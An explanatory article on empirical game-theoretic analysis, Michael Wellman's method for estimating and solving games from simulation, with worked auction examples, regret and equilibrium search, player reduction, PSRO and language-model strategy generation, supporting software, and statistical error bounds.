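# Empirical game-theoretic analysis: Michael Wellman's method for strategic reasoning from simulation

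## Why and how a game is built from simulation

Empirical game-theoretic analysis (EGTA) is a method for studying strategic situations that are too complicated to write down and solve as a mathematical game. The analyst builds a simulator of the situation, runs it many times with agents that follow different strategies, and estimates from the results what each strategy earns against the others. The estimates form a small game, which the analyst then solves. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, named the method in 2006, and his group developed much of it. Researchers have since used it on auctions, markets, recreational games and computer security.

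### The basic terms, in a small game

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A game in normal form, the simplest form, has a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every profile, which is a choice of one strategy for every player. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, a survey of the field by Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2025), illustrates this with the textbook game Bach or Stravinsky. Two people each choose a concert. They want to go together, but the first prefers Bach and the second prefers Stravinsky. In each cell below, the first number is the first player's payoff.

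| | Second player: Bach | Second player: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: Bach** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **First player: Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Suppose both players choose Bach. A deviation is a change of strategy by one player while the others keep theirs. Here, it would leave that player alone at a concert with a payoff of 0, so each player's choice is a best response, the strategy that earns the most given what the others play. A profile in which everyone plays a best response is a Nash equilibrium. Both choosing Bach is therefore a Nash equilibrium, as is both choosing Stravinsky.

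In a third equilibrium, each player uses a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over that player's strategies. If the first player picks Bach with probability 3/5 and the second with probability 2/5, each expects a payoff of 1.2 from either concert, so neither can gain by changing strategy. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium when players can use mixed strategies.

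Regret measures how far a profile is from equilibrium. It is the most that any player could gain by deviating:

regret(σ) = the largest value, over every player i and every strategy s′ open to i, of u_i(s′, σ₋ᵢ) − u_i(σ)

Here σ is the profile, u_i is player i's payoff, and σ₋ᵢ is what everyone except i plays. If the first player goes to Bach and the second to Stravinsky, both get 0 and either could gain 2 by joining the other, so the regret is 2. If each goes to the concert they like less, the regret is 3. A Nash equilibrium has zero regret. An approximate equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, is a profile whose regret is at most a stated small amount ε.

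Bach or Stravinsky also shows a well-known weakness of the equilibrium concept. A game can have several equilibria, and the theory may not determine which one people will play. Reeves (2005), in *Generating Trading Agent Strategies*, a doctoral thesis from Wellman's group, answers that many practical uses need only one. If someone distributes software that plays an equilibrium strategy, no recipient has a reason to modify it unless they expect others to modify theirs. That is a fair answer for a designer who distributes the software, but it helps less in predicting what independently written programs will do.

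Most situations of interest involve many moves and private information, but the normal form can still represent them. A strategy is then a rule for choosing an action at every point based on what the player knows, and the payoff is an average over chance events. In an auction, for example, a strategy is a rule for bidding given what the goods are worth to the bidder and what has happened so far. In EGTA, a strategy is usually a program, and its payoff is what the program earns on average.

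### Why simulate at all

Some games can be solved with algebra. For example, in a sealed-bid auction of one item, suppose two bidders have private values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. In equilibrium, each bids half their value. Small changes make such games much harder to solve, and general-purpose software can handle only small versions. Reeves reduced this auction to nine possible values and nine possible bids, and Gambit, then the standard solver for finite games, took 90 minutes of processor time to solve it. With eleven of each, it took 23 hours. The machine had 450 MHz processors, so the times are dated, but the solver's worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the game tree, and the tree grows with the fourth power of the number of values and bids. Reeves ultimately wanted to analyze a travel-shopping tournament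 in which each agent takes part in dozens of simultaneous auctions.

Economists usually make a market model solvable by keeping the features that seem to matter and leaving out the rest. Wellman and colleagues grant that this has produced deep insights, but they object that the conclusions depend on assumptions made out of necessity. Anyone applying those conclusions to a real case therefore has to judge whether the missing complications matter. The omissions may also be systematic, since features that are hard to model are likely to be left out of one model after another.

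Agent-based modelling, a form of simulation that developed in the social sciences, represents a market or a conflict as a population of interacting programs. It copes well with agents that differ from each other and with dynamics as complex as the modeller likes. But the modeller has to decide how the agents behave, and early advocates of the approach tended to reject strict rationality and equilibrium as guides. Wellman and colleagues regard agent-based modelling on its own as in a sense too flexible, because a modeller can produce a very wide range of outcomes by choosing the agents' behaviour. For example, a simulated market may crash only because its traders follow a rule that no sensible trader would keep following.

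According to the summary of a US National Science Foundation grant to the University of Michigan, which ran from 2005 to 2008, designers of complex markets had to resort either to highly stylized models or to simulation and experiment without strategic analysis. EGTA takes the payoffs from simulation and uses game theory to decide which behaviour to take seriously, so it inherits game theory's assumptions about rationality. Most EGTA work uses Nash equilibrium, but an analyst who doubts that the players will reach one can apply a different solution concept to the same estimated payoffs, such as quantal response equilibrium, which models approximately rational players.

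### Where the method came from

The idea of solving a game over a limited set of strategies is older than the name "empirical game-theoretic analysis". Armantier, Florens and Richard (1998), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Models*, proposed a "constrained strategic equilibrium" for games with private information, which is computed by restricting what the players may do and then solving the game with the help of random simulation. Wellman and colleagues cite the 2000 version of that paper as the first statement of the concept they know of.

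The earliest known explicit game model estimated by simulating hand-designed strategies is in a chapter of Walsh's 2001 Michigan thesis, *Market protocols for decentralized supply chain formation*. In Walsh's game, firms bid in a combined auction that determined whether a supply chain formed and which firms belonged to it. Walsh simulated combinations of bidding strategies from one parametrised family and looked for approximate equilibria among them. Walsh then joined a group at IBM that was modelling software agents in online markets. Their 2002 paper studied pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents and three strategies, and was the first in which researchers argued openly for equilibrium analysis of games derived from simulation.

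Two lines of research followed. One used ideas from evolutionary biology to study how a population of agents might shift from one strategy to another. The other, on strategic reasoning, became a long programme at Michigan. It began in 2003 with auctions that sell several items at the same time through rising bids, and much of its later work grew out of the Trading Agent Competition, a series of market tournaments for software agents.

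The name "empirical game-theoretic analysis" (EGTA) comes from a conference paper, *Methods for Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, 2006), which presents an emerging methodology for bridging the gap between game theory and simulation. Two years later, *Searching for Approximate Equilibria in Empirical Games* (Jordan, Vorobeychik and Wellman, 2008) used the term for a line of work by several groups. "Empirical" refers to the methods (simulation, sampling, search, machine learning), in contrast to the deductive style that prevailed in game theory at the time. The data normally come from a simulator, and an EGTA study need not include any observations of real bidders or traders.

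### The three steps, worked through on an auction

The three basic steps of an analysis are to parametrise the strategy space, estimate the empirical game, and solve it. Reeves's version adds a final check on how good the solution is in the full game, which includes every strategy the simulator accepts. Wellman and colleagues give an example small enough to follow by hand, in which three bidders compete for three items sold one after another. In each round everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder gets the item and pays that bid. A bidder's payoff is the value of the items they win minus what they pay.

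In the full game, a strategy can be any rule that turns a bidder's valuation and the results so far into a bid. There are far too many such rules to list, so the analyst parametrises the strategies by choosing a simple family of rules. In this example, each bidder bids a fixed fraction of the item's marginal value, which is how much the item would add to the value of what the bidder has already won if they won nothing further. Suppose one item is worth 80 to a bidder and two are worth 130. Once the bidder has won one item, the marginal value of the second is 50, so with a fraction of 0.3 they bid 15. The example allows the fractions 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The game limited to these strategies is called the restricted game.

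To estimate the payoffs, Wellman and colleagues ran the simulator 10,000 times for each distinct profile and averaged the results. These averages make up the empirical game, an estimated model of the restricted game. The three bidders are alike before their valuations are drawn, so a profile is defined by how many of them use each fraction.

| Bidders at 0.3 | Payoff at 0.3 | Bidders at 0.5 | Payoff at 0.5 | Bidders at 0.7 | Payoff at 0.7 |
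|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.5 | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 2 | 44.7 | 1 | 44.2 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 39.8 | 0 | – | 1 | 28.9 |
| 1 | 36.9 | 2 | 40.9 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 32.0 | 1 | 37.6 | 1 | 27.0 |
| 1 | 28.0 | 0 | – | 2 | 25.6 |
| 0 | – | 3 | 36.8 | 0 | – |
| 0 | – | 2 | 33.3 | 1 | 25.6 |
| 0 | – | 1 | 29.9 | 2 | 23.9 |
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 3 | 22.0 |

**Solving the game.** When everyone is at 0.3, each bidder earns 51.5. If one bidder moves to 0.5, that bidder earns 44.2 (second row), and a move to 0.7 earns 28.9 (third row). Both switches lower that bidder's earnings, so the regret is 0 and the profile is a Nash equilibrium of the empirical game. When everyone is at 0.5, each earns 36.8, and a bidder who drops to 0.3 earns 36.9, so the regret is 0.1. When everyone is at 0.7, each earns 22.0 and could earn 29.9 by switching to 0.5, so the regret is 7.9.

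Calculating the regret of a mixed strategy takes a little more arithmetic. Suppose each bidder tosses a coin between 0.3 and 0.5. Each bidder then faces two others who are both at 0.3 a quarter of the time, split half of the time, and both at 0.5 a quarter of the time. Playing 0.3 against them earns 51.5/4 + 44.7/2 + 36.9/4, or 44.45. Playing 0.5 earns 40.7, and playing 0.7 about 27.1. Tossing the coin earns the average of the first two, about 42.6, so the regret is about 1.9.

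Everyone using 0.3 is the only equilibrium in this empirical game. The fraction 0.7 always earns less than 0.3, so no sensible bidder uses it, and once it is removed, 0.5 always earns less than 0.3 too. The evidence that 0.3 is an equilibrium is stronger than the evidence that it is the only one, because the first depends on a margin of 7.3 and the second on a margin of 0.1, between 36.9 and 36.8. Because of rounding alone, the unrounded gap between those two averages could be anything from almost nothing to 0.2. If a bidder's payoff varied from run to run with a standard deviation of, say, 30, the average of 10,000 runs would have a standard error of about 0.3. The true order of the two payoffs could then easily be the reverse, which would make everyone using 0.5 a second equilibrium. This is a good reason to report regret instead of a plain yes or no, since everyone using 0.5 is very nearly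 an equilibrium whichever payoff is higher.

The answer also depends on the number of bidders. Wellman and colleagues give part of the table for a five-bidder version. When all five play 0.3, each earns 37.6, but a single bidder who moves up to 0.5 earns 39.2, so the profile has a regret of 1.6 and is no longer an equilibrium. As one would expect, bidders lose more by bidding low when there is more competition.

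### Counting players instead of naming them

Three bidders with three strategies each can form 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 profiles, but the table above has only ten rows because the game is symmetric. A game is symmetric if all players have the same strategies and payoff function, and a player's payoff from a strategy depends only on how many of the others play each strategy. It therefore doesn't matter which bidder plays 0.7. A table that lists profiles by how many players use each strategy is called a heuristic payoff table. Walsh and the IBM researchers introduced it in their 2002 paper. "Heuristic" refers to the hand-designed strategies that the table compares.

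For n players and s strategies, the number of distinct profiles in a symmetric game is

(n + s − 1)! / (n! × (s − 1)!)

A symmetric game with three agents and three strategies has 10 distinct profiles, because only the number of agents playing each strategy matters. With twenty agents and three strategies, the largest size in the IBM work, there are 231, compared with about 3.5 billion if one tracks which agent plays each strategy.

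Many situations are only partly symmetric. Buyers in a market, for example, resemble other buyers but not sellers. In a role-symmetric game, players are divided into roles and are interchangeable within each role, so the analyst only needs to count how many players in each role use each strategy. With ten buyers, ten sellers and two strategies per role, anywhere from 0 to 10 buyers can use the first buyer strategy, which gives 11 possibilities. The sellers also have 11, so there are 11 × 11 = 121 profiles. Tracking each player individually would give 2²⁰ profiles, a little over a million. Any game is role-symmetric if every player has their own role, but then the number of profiles isn't reduced.

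Even a symmetric game with 15 players and 15 strategies has 77,558,760 distinct profiles. At 10,000 runs per profile and one second per run, filling in the table would take a single processor more than 24,000 years. Checking one proposed solution takes far less computation. To compute the regret of the profile in which all 15 play the same strategy, the analyst needs only that profile and the 14 that a single deviation can lead to. So nobody tries to fill in a table of that size. Analysts instead choose which profiles to simulate, or use player reduction, which approximates a game of many players by one with few.

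Another option is to estimate the missing payoffs from known ones. Wellman and colleagues try this in the auction by adding a fourth fraction, 0.4. Averaging the payoffs for 0.3 and 0.5 against two bidders at 0.3 gives an estimate of 47.85 for 0.4, while simulating the profile gives 50.48. That error of 2.63 could reverse a margin of 0.1 but not one of 7.3. They also mention richer ways of fitting payoffs, including neural networks, whose errors would likewise have to be small relative to the margins.

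### Between the model and the world

An equilibrium of an empirical game is established only for that game. The game differs from the situation the analyst cares about in three ways, which call for different remedies.

The simulator simplifies the situation it models. In the auction example, it draws the bidders' valuations from an assumed distribution and treats the items as identical. Real bidders may value the items differently, or know things about each other that the simulator leaves out. Running the simulator more times won't reveal such errors, because every run makes the same assumptions. Finding them requires evidence from outside the simulator, or at least a test of whether the answer changes when the assumptions do.

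The analyst also leaves strategies out. The auction's equilibrium is at 0.3, the lowest fraction on offer, and the table does not show whether a bidder could do better at 0.2. In the extra simulation, a bidder who moves from 0.3 to 0.4 earns 50.48 instead of 51.5, so there is no gain from that deviation. All these strategies ignore the chance of winning a later item more cheaply, and a bidder who planned ahead might beat them all. Regret in the empirical game covers only deviations to strategies the analyst has included, so a profile can have zero regret even if a player would gain by switching to an untried strategy. The main remedy is strategy generation, the search for new strategies to add.

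Finally, the payoffs are noisy, since each is an average over a limited number of random runs. This gap is the easiest to narrow, because more runs shrink the error. But the error falls only with the square root of the number of runs, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. In the auction, that would mean a million runs per profile. With the assumed standard deviation of 30, the standard error would fall to about 0.03, which should be enough to detect a true difference of 0.1. Error bounds can be used to quantify the remaining uncertainty.

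## How equilibria are found, and the software that does it

### Searching with an unfinished payoff table

Checking whether a profile is an equilibrium is easier than finding a profile worth checking. When everyone plays the same strategy, the check takes very few simulations, as in the 15-player game above. Checking a mixed strategy takes more. *Scaling Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Cassell 2014), a Michigan thesis, uses the example of a market with 100 interchangeable traders and three strategies. The game has 5,151 distinct profiles, and checking a mix of two strategies requires simulating 201 of them: 101 in which all the traders use those two, and 100 in which one trader uses the third.

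The search that Wellman and colleagues describe starts with small sets of strategies and extends them when it has to:

1. Simulate every profile that uses only the strategies in a small set, and solve that restricted game. Its equilibrium is a candidate.
2. Simulate every profile in which one player leaves the candidate for a strategy outside the set.
3. If a deviation gains more than the tolerance ε, it refutes the candidate. If none does, the candidate is confirmed as an approximate equilibrium of the empirical game.
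4. If no candidate survives, take the strategies that a refuted candidate used, add the best response to it, and return to step 1 with the larger set.

The search stops when it has at least one confirmed candidate and none left to test.

Suppose the analyst of the three-bidder auction starts with only the fraction 0.7. In the candidate equilibrium, everyone plays 0.7 and earns 22.0. A bidder who moves to 0.3 earns 28.0 and one who moves to 0.5 earns 29.9, so the candidate fails and the analyst adds 0.5 to the set. In the equilibrium of the game with 0.5 and 0.7, everyone plays 0.5 and earns 36.8. A bidder who moves to 0.3 earns 36.9, which is 0.1 more.

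The next step depends on the tolerance, ε. With a tolerance of 0.5, the search stops here and reports everyone playing 0.5, after simulating six of the ten profiles. With a tolerance of 0.05, it adds 0.3, finds the equilibrium at 0.3, tests the deviation to 0.7, and stops after nine profiles. If the analyst had started with 0.3, three profiles would have been enough. A study should report the starting set and the tolerance, because they can affect both the number of profiles simulated and the answer. The search also treats each payoff as exact, so noise alone can make a candidate fail.

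Adding best responses doesn't always lead to an equilibrium. Wellman and colleagues give a three-player game with strategies A, B and C that works like rock-paper-scissors. When only A and B are allowed, the equilibrium is everyone playing A, but a player would gain by switching to C. Similarly, A beats the all-B equilibrium when only B and C are allowed, and B beats the all-C equilibrium when only A and C are allowed. The analyst can simulate every profile except the one where each player uses a different strategy and still have no confirmed equilibrium. The search then has to extend a strategy set without a best response to guide it, and in the worst case it simulates every profile.

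Minimum-regret-first search, which Jordan and colleagues proposed in 2008, is a simpler method for finding an equilibrium without mixing. For each simulated profile, it records the largest gain found so far from deviating. It then simulates another deviation from the profile where that gain is smallest. Cassell adapted the method to request several profiles at a time, since a computer cluster can simulate them in parallel.

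### Solving each restricted game

Step 1 needs a way to solve a game once its payoffs are known. The usual choice is replicator dynamics, which comes from evolutionary biology. A strategy that earns more than the current average becomes more common, and one that earns less becomes rarer. As an algorithm, it starts with a mixed strategy σ₀ that all players share and repeats this update:

σₜ₊₁(s) = σₜ(s) × [1 + α × (U_s(σₜ) − Ū(σₜ))]

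Here σₜ(s) is the probability of strategy s after t steps. U_s(σₜ) is the deviation payoff of s, the average amount one player earns by playing s while everyone else draws strategies from σₜ. Ū(σₜ) is the average of the deviation payoffs of all strategies, weighted by their current probabilities, and α is a small positive step size.

When the auction's bidders choose between 0.3 and 0.5 with equal probability, the deviation payoffs are 44.45 for 0.3 and 40.7 for 0.5, with an average of about 42.6. If α is 0.1, one step raises the probability of 0.3 from 0.5 to about 0.59. Further steps move it towards 1.

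The method has several weaknesses. The update multiplies the old probability, so a strategy that starts at zero stays there. For example, if everyone starts at 0.7, nothing changes, even though that profile isn't an equilibrium. The probabilities can also cycle without settling. A single run finds at most one equilibrium. In Bach or Stravinsky, with a separate mix for each player, almost every starting point leads to one of the two concerts, and the mixed equilibrium is unstable. Analysts therefore start from many mixes, calculate the regret of each end point, and keep those with low regret.

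Even many starts may not find a solution, so a backup solver is needed. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman (2023), in *Data Structures for Deviation Payoffs*, recommend also running gradient descent on the sum of the gains from deviating:

g(σ) = the sum, over all strategies s, of max(0, U_s(σ) − Ū(σ))

This sum is zero exactly at an equilibrium, and gradient descent changes the mix in the direction that reduces it fastest. In one game with 100 players and three strategies, both methods found the same three equilibria, replicator dynamics alone found two more, and gradient descent alone found another six. Gradient descent took about ten times as long as replicator dynamics in these tests, and it isn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium either. Complete algorithms, such as simplicial subdivision, always find one but are many orders of magnitude slower. The lack of a guarantee matters because the candidate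 search is only sure to finish with an equilibrium if its solver always returns one.

Both fast methods spend most of their time calculating deviation payoffs, which requires averaging over every way the opponents could divide among the strategies. Two opponents with two strategies can divide in only three ways, but 99 opponents with six strategies can divide in about 92 million. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman index the payoffs by what the opponents do, calculate the fixed part of each probability in advance, and arrange the numbers so that a graphics processor can handle many at once.

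The resulting speedup is roughly ten-thousand-fold for games with many players. Their program calculated deviation payoffs for 384 players faster than the older data structure, a lookup table of profiles, could for 12. That table is already much smaller than the full payoff matrix that Wellman and colleagues name as the baseline.

The speedup makes the game faster to solve but doesn't reduce the time needed for simulation. A game with 100 players and six strategies now fits in a computer's memory, but it has about 97 million profiles. At one second per run and one run per profile, one processor would need about three years to simulate them all.

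### Replacing many players with a few

Player reduction uses a few players to represent many agents. It relies on payoffs changing smoothly with the number of agents using a strategy, so that payoffs are nearly the same whether, say, 10 or 11 of 25 agents use it.

In hierarchical reduction, each player in the reduced game controls an equal share of the agents. If 25 agents are reduced to 5 players, each player chooses one strategy for 5 agents. In the reduced profile (2, 1, 2), two players use the first strategy, one uses the second and two use the third. The payoffs for this profile come from the full-game profile (10, 5, 10).

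A Nash equilibrium depends on what one agent can gain by changing strategy alone, but in this reduced game agents never move alone. Wiedenbeck and Wellman (2012), in *Scaling Simulation-Based Game Analysis through Deviation-Preserving Reduction*, illustrate the problem with agents who pay to create links in a network. It may be an equilibrium for nobody to create links, because one agent's links are worth less than they cost. But five agents moving together might build enough of a network to make the links worthwhile, so the reduced game would miss that equilibrium. The reduced game can also show an equilibrium that doesn't exist in the full game. If five agents leaving at once would collapse the network, everyone paying for links can look stable, even though a single agent could stop paying and keep the benefits.

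Wiedenbeck and Wellman proposed deviation-preserving reduction to fix this. Each reduced player controls just one agent, and treats the other reduced players as standing for everyone else. With 25 agents and 5 players, the other 4 players stand for 24 agents, or 6 each. The profile (2, 1, 2) now takes its payoffs from three full profiles:

| Strategy of the player | The other four players | The 24 agents they stand for | Full profile, with the player's own agent |
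|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 1, 2) | (6, 6, 12) | (7, 6, 12) |
| Second | (2, 0, 2) | (12, 0, 12) | (12, 1, 12) |
| Third | (2, 1, 1) | (12, 6, 6) | (12, 6, 7) |

From each simulation, the analyst uses only the payoff to the strategy in that row. In general, to reduce N agents to n players, the analyst multiplies the counts of the other players by (N − 1)/(n − 1) and adds one agent for the player's own strategy. If the division isn't exact, the analyst has to round.

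Deviation-preserving reduction needs more simulation than hierarchical reduction, but far less than the full game. With 25 agents and five strategies, the full game has 23,751 profiles. Hierarchical reduction to five players needs 126 of them, and deviation-preserving reduction needs 350. Both methods represent mixed strategies coarsely, because five players can use at most five strategies at once. The equilibrium of a reduced game is therefore best treated as another candidate. The analyst can test it in the full game by fixing one agent's strategy, repeatedly drawing the other agents' strategies from the equilibrium mix, and simulating the results.

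### Adding new strategies

The methods described so far use a fixed list of strategies. Strategy generation expands that list in an outer loop around the equilibrium search. Each pass solves the empirical game, searches the full game for a strategy that does well against the solution, and adds it to the list.

The double oracle method, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2003 for two-player games, finds each player's best response to the current equilibrium and adds it to the game. If the best responses are already in the game, the method stops, because the current equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game.

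A small symmetric game from Jordan and colleagues, reprinted by Wellman and colleagues, shows why the order in which strategies are added matters. It has two players and four strategies. Strategies 1, 2 and 3 earn 1, 2 and 3 whatever the opponent does. Strategy 4 earns 4, 6, 8 and 4 against strategies 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively. If the analyst adds the strategies in numerical order, the regret of the solution in the full game rises from 3 to 4 to 5, and falls to 0 only when strategy 4 is added. The double oracle method also has a regret of 3 if it starts with strategy 1. But it adds strategy 4 next, because that is the best response to strategy 1, and is then finished.

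In that game, anyone can read the best response off the table. In a simulated market, finding it is a hard problem in itself. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, use deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by trial and error. Each round has four steps:

1. Estimate the payoffs among the current strategies by simulation.
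2. Choose a target, which is a mix of strategies for the opponents to play. The rule that chooses it is called the meta-strategy solver.
3. For each player, train a new network over many simulated games, drawing the opponents' strategies from the target each time.
4. Add the trained networks to the empirical game as new strategies.

If the meta-strategy solver selects a Nash equilibrium, PSRO is the double oracle method with learned best responses. If the solver gives every strategy found so far the same probability, PSRO is essentially fictitious play, a procedure from 1951 in which players respond to the average of past play. If the solver selects only the newest strategy, PSRO is self-play in a symmetric game.

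Lanctot and colleagues wanted this choice because a network trained only against the current equilibrium can become too specialised and may do badly against strategies that the equilibrium leaves out. One of their solvers therefore gives every strategy at least a minimum probability, which also keeps the target from changing too abruptly between rounds.

Training does not guarantee a true best response, so when PSRO stops finding improvements, there may be none left, or training may have failed to find them.

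### Strategies written by a language model

A trained network is also hard to interpret, so an analyst can measure what it earns but can't easily find out why. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, keep the PSRO loop but have a large language model write each new strategy as a computer program. The model is given the rules of the game, the required program format, and either the source code of the strategies in the current equilibrium or a summary of what they do. It is then told to write a best response, with comments if the analyst wants them.

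They compared three ways of using the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), in runs of 20 rounds each. In the first, the model writes one program without revising it. In the second, it makes up to ten revisions to a program that loses to the current equilibrium. In the third, an evolutionary system called AlphaEvolve uses the model to produce many variants and builds on those that score best.

One test game was rock-paper-scissors repeated 1,000 times, in which a good player spots patterns in the opponent's throws. Hennes and colleagues played the final strategies against 43 programs, most of them from old competitions. The last column below is the average score minus the worst loss.

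| Method | Average score | Worst loss to any program | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, one attempt, from summaries | 130.2 | 66.7 | 63.5 |
| Language model with revisions, from source code | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| Language model with AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| PSRO with deep reinforcement learning | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |
| Language model choosing each throw itself | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |

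The written programs did far better than standard PSRO, but standard PSRO is a weak baseline here. A player who throws at random should score about zero in every column, far better than the trained networks did. The language model may also have learned about these well-known competitions from its training data. And the worst loss against 43 fixed programs is only a lower limit on what a purpose-built opponent could win. The experiment does show that a language model can carry out the best-response step by writing programs that people can read, at least in a small two-player game.

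### From a simulator to a reported equilibrium

Wellman's group has built software for most of this process. EGTAOnline runs the simulations and stores the results, gameanalysis represents and solves the games, and egta runs the candidate search under the name "quiesce". One example in the egta documentation, a simulated market of buyers and sellers called cdasim, uses all three.

The analyst first writthe simulator, in any programming language. It has to read a file that assigns a strategy to every player, run the market, and write the payoffs to another file. In a sample input file from EGTA Online, two bidders use a strategy called "Shade1", a third uses "Shade2", and four sellers choose between two auction formats.

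The analyst then uploads the simulator to EGTAOnline and creates a scheduler, which turns a short description into a list of profiles to run. Cassell, who developed the system, describes schedulers for different steps of the search. One requests every profile over a set of strategies, another adds every profile in which one player deviates to a strategy outside that set, and a third requests the profiles that a player reduction needs. EGTAOnline sends the jobs to a computer cluster and stores the resulting payoffs. It also records failed runs, which analysts need to investigate. If a simulator always crashes in the same market conditions, the stored payoffs will omit those conditions and their averages will be biased.

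EGTAOnline's database stores each profile with the full set of agents, even when it was simulated for a reduced game. An analyst who later moves to a finer reduction, or adds a strategy, can therefore reuse the earlier runs. EGTAOnline combines data only if they come from the same simulator with the same settings and the same division of players into roles. In its first three years, it collected about 27 million observations of 560,000 profiles.

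Next, the analyst downloads the payoffs as a game, which gameanalysis stores in role-symmetric form. The software can calculate deviation payoffs, find best responses, restrict the game to fewer strategies, and generate the starting mixes the solvers need.

The egta package automatically alternates between simulating and solving. In the example, one command specifies the game's number on EGTAOnline, runs quiesce, and uses deviation-preserving reduction to shrink the market to two buyers and two sellers. The program fetches the existing payoffs, solves the restricted games, and requests further profiles if a candidate equilibrium still needs testing. Quiesce can also call a simulator directly on the analyst's own machine, but it then takes only one payoff sample per profile by default, which is far too few for a noisy market.

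The analyst reports the equilibrium as one set of probabilities over the buyers' strategies and another over the sellers', ideally with its regret. In this example, the regret would be for a market with two buyers and two sellers, so the analyst would still have to test the equilibrium in the market with all the traders.

The owner of the EGTAOnline code archived it on 28 June 2018, making it read-only. A University of Michigan catalogue entry, *An Experiment Manager for Simulation-Based Game Studies*, credits Wellman and Cassell and still links to that code. gameanalysis is free to use and modify under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to the University of Michigan's *Game Analysis*. Its code page, EGTA Online's *Game Analysis*, had no archive notice in March 2026, but it may not be actively maintained. The status of egta is even less clear. Its version number is 0.0.26, and one of its modes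 depends on EGTAOnline. A new study could use gameanalysis to solve its games, but should plan to schedule its own simulations.

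## What proofs and tests on known games show

A reported equilibrium can be wrong because the payoffs are noisy, the player reduction is too coarse, or a strategy is missing. Some researchers have proved limits on these errors that hold for every game meeting certain conditions. Others have run the methods on games small enough to solve exactly and compared the results with the exact solutions.

### From payoff error to regret

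Suppose every payoff in the empirical game is within ε of its true value, the average that unlimited simulation would give. Regret is the difference between two payoffs, one for deviating and one for staying. In the worst case, one is ε too high and the other ε too low, so the estimated regret of a profile is within 2ε of its true regret in the restricted game. The same bound applies to mixed strategies, because their payoffs are weighted averages of payoffs in the empirical game, and averaging can't increase the largest error.

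Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald (2020) proved two guarantees on this basis in *Improved Algorithms for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games*. A true equilibrium has zero regret, so its estimated regret is at most 2ε. An analyst who keeps every profile whose estimated regret is at most 2ε therefore misses no true equilibrium. Some of these profiles may not be equilibria, but their true regret is at most 2ε + 2ε = 4ε.

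In the three-bidder auction, when everyone bids 0.3, each bidder earns an estimated 7.3 more than the best deviation would. Everyone bidding 0.3 is therefore a true equilibrium of the restricted game as long as no payoff estimate is off by more than 3.65. Everyone bidding 0.5 has an estimated regret of 0.1. If payoff estimates may be off by up to 0.3, its true regret could be anything from 0 to 0.7.

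To use these guarantees, the analyst has to know how many runs will keep every error below ε. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that an average of bounded random numbers falls far from its true value. Applied to every payoff at once, it gives

m ≥ c² ln(2|Γ|/δ) / (2ε²)

Here m is the number of runs per profile, c is the width of the range of possible payoffs, and |Γ| is the number of payoffs to estimate. The analyst accepts a probability δ that at least one estimate is off by more than ε. The formula divides δ equally among the payoffs, and the 2 inside the logarithm allows for errors in both directions.

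With a payoff range of 10, 30 payoffs, δ = 0.05 and ε = 1, the formula requires 355 runs per profile. Reducing ε to 0.1 raises that to about 35,500. The number of payoffs matters much less. With 30,000 payoffs and ε back at 1, each profile needs 700 runs. The total number of runs still grows quickly because there are more profiles to simulate.

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of payoffs, so a rare extreme payoff increases the number of runs it requires, even if nearly all payoffs are close together. Bennett's inequality also uses the variance. If no payoff in the example has a variance above 1, it requires 62 runs for ε = 1 and 1,891 for ε = 0.1. Analysts rarely know the variance in advance, so Areyan Viqueira and colleagues derived a version that estimates it from the same runs and adds a margin for error in the estimate. They also proposed sampling in stages and no longer sampling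 payoffs that don't need further refining. In their tests, this gave the same guarantees with far fewer samples, especially in two-player games with ten or more strategies each.

With too few runs, an empirical game can have spurious equilibria, which are profiles that count as equilibria only because of sampling error. Wellman and colleagues looked for them in 100 random versions of a three-player auction with three bidding fractions. They simulated each of the 27 unmixed profiles 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 times, and used 10,000 runs to decide which equilibria were real. Many spurious equilibria appeared at 100 runs, and their number fell steadily as the runs increased. Part of the drop occurred because the tolerance for counting a profile as an equilibrium also shrank with more runs.

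None of these bounds covers strategies that the analyst left out. Adding a strategy can't lower a profile's regret, and may raise it, because the old deviations are still available. In the four-strategy game from Jordan and colleagues described earlier, the profile in which both players use strategy 1 has a regret of 0 when no other strategy is included. Adding strategies 2, 3 and 4 in turn raises its regret to 1, 2 and 3. More simulations of strategy 1 alone would not reveal this. Wellman and colleagues acknowledge that strong theory connecting restricted games to full games is mostly lacking, so confidence in that connection generally rests on experiments.

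### How cautious the bounds are

The bounds must hold in the worst case, so they can greatly overstate the error in a particular game. Wellman and colleagues illustrate this with an auction simple enough to calculate exactly. Two bidders compete for two items, and each bids either 0.3 or 0.7 of an item's marginal value. The estimates below are averages of only 20 runs per profile.

| Bidder's fraction | Opponent's fraction | True payoff | Estimated payoff |
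|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 5.68 | 5.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 4.40 | 4.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.71 | 1.96 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.43 | 2.66 |

The largest error is 0.25. Bennett's inequality, given the true variance, bounds the error at about 5.63 with 95% confidence. Under that bound, an equilibrium of the estimated game could have a true regret of up to 11.3. This is about twice the largest payoff in the table, so the guarantee is useless in practice.

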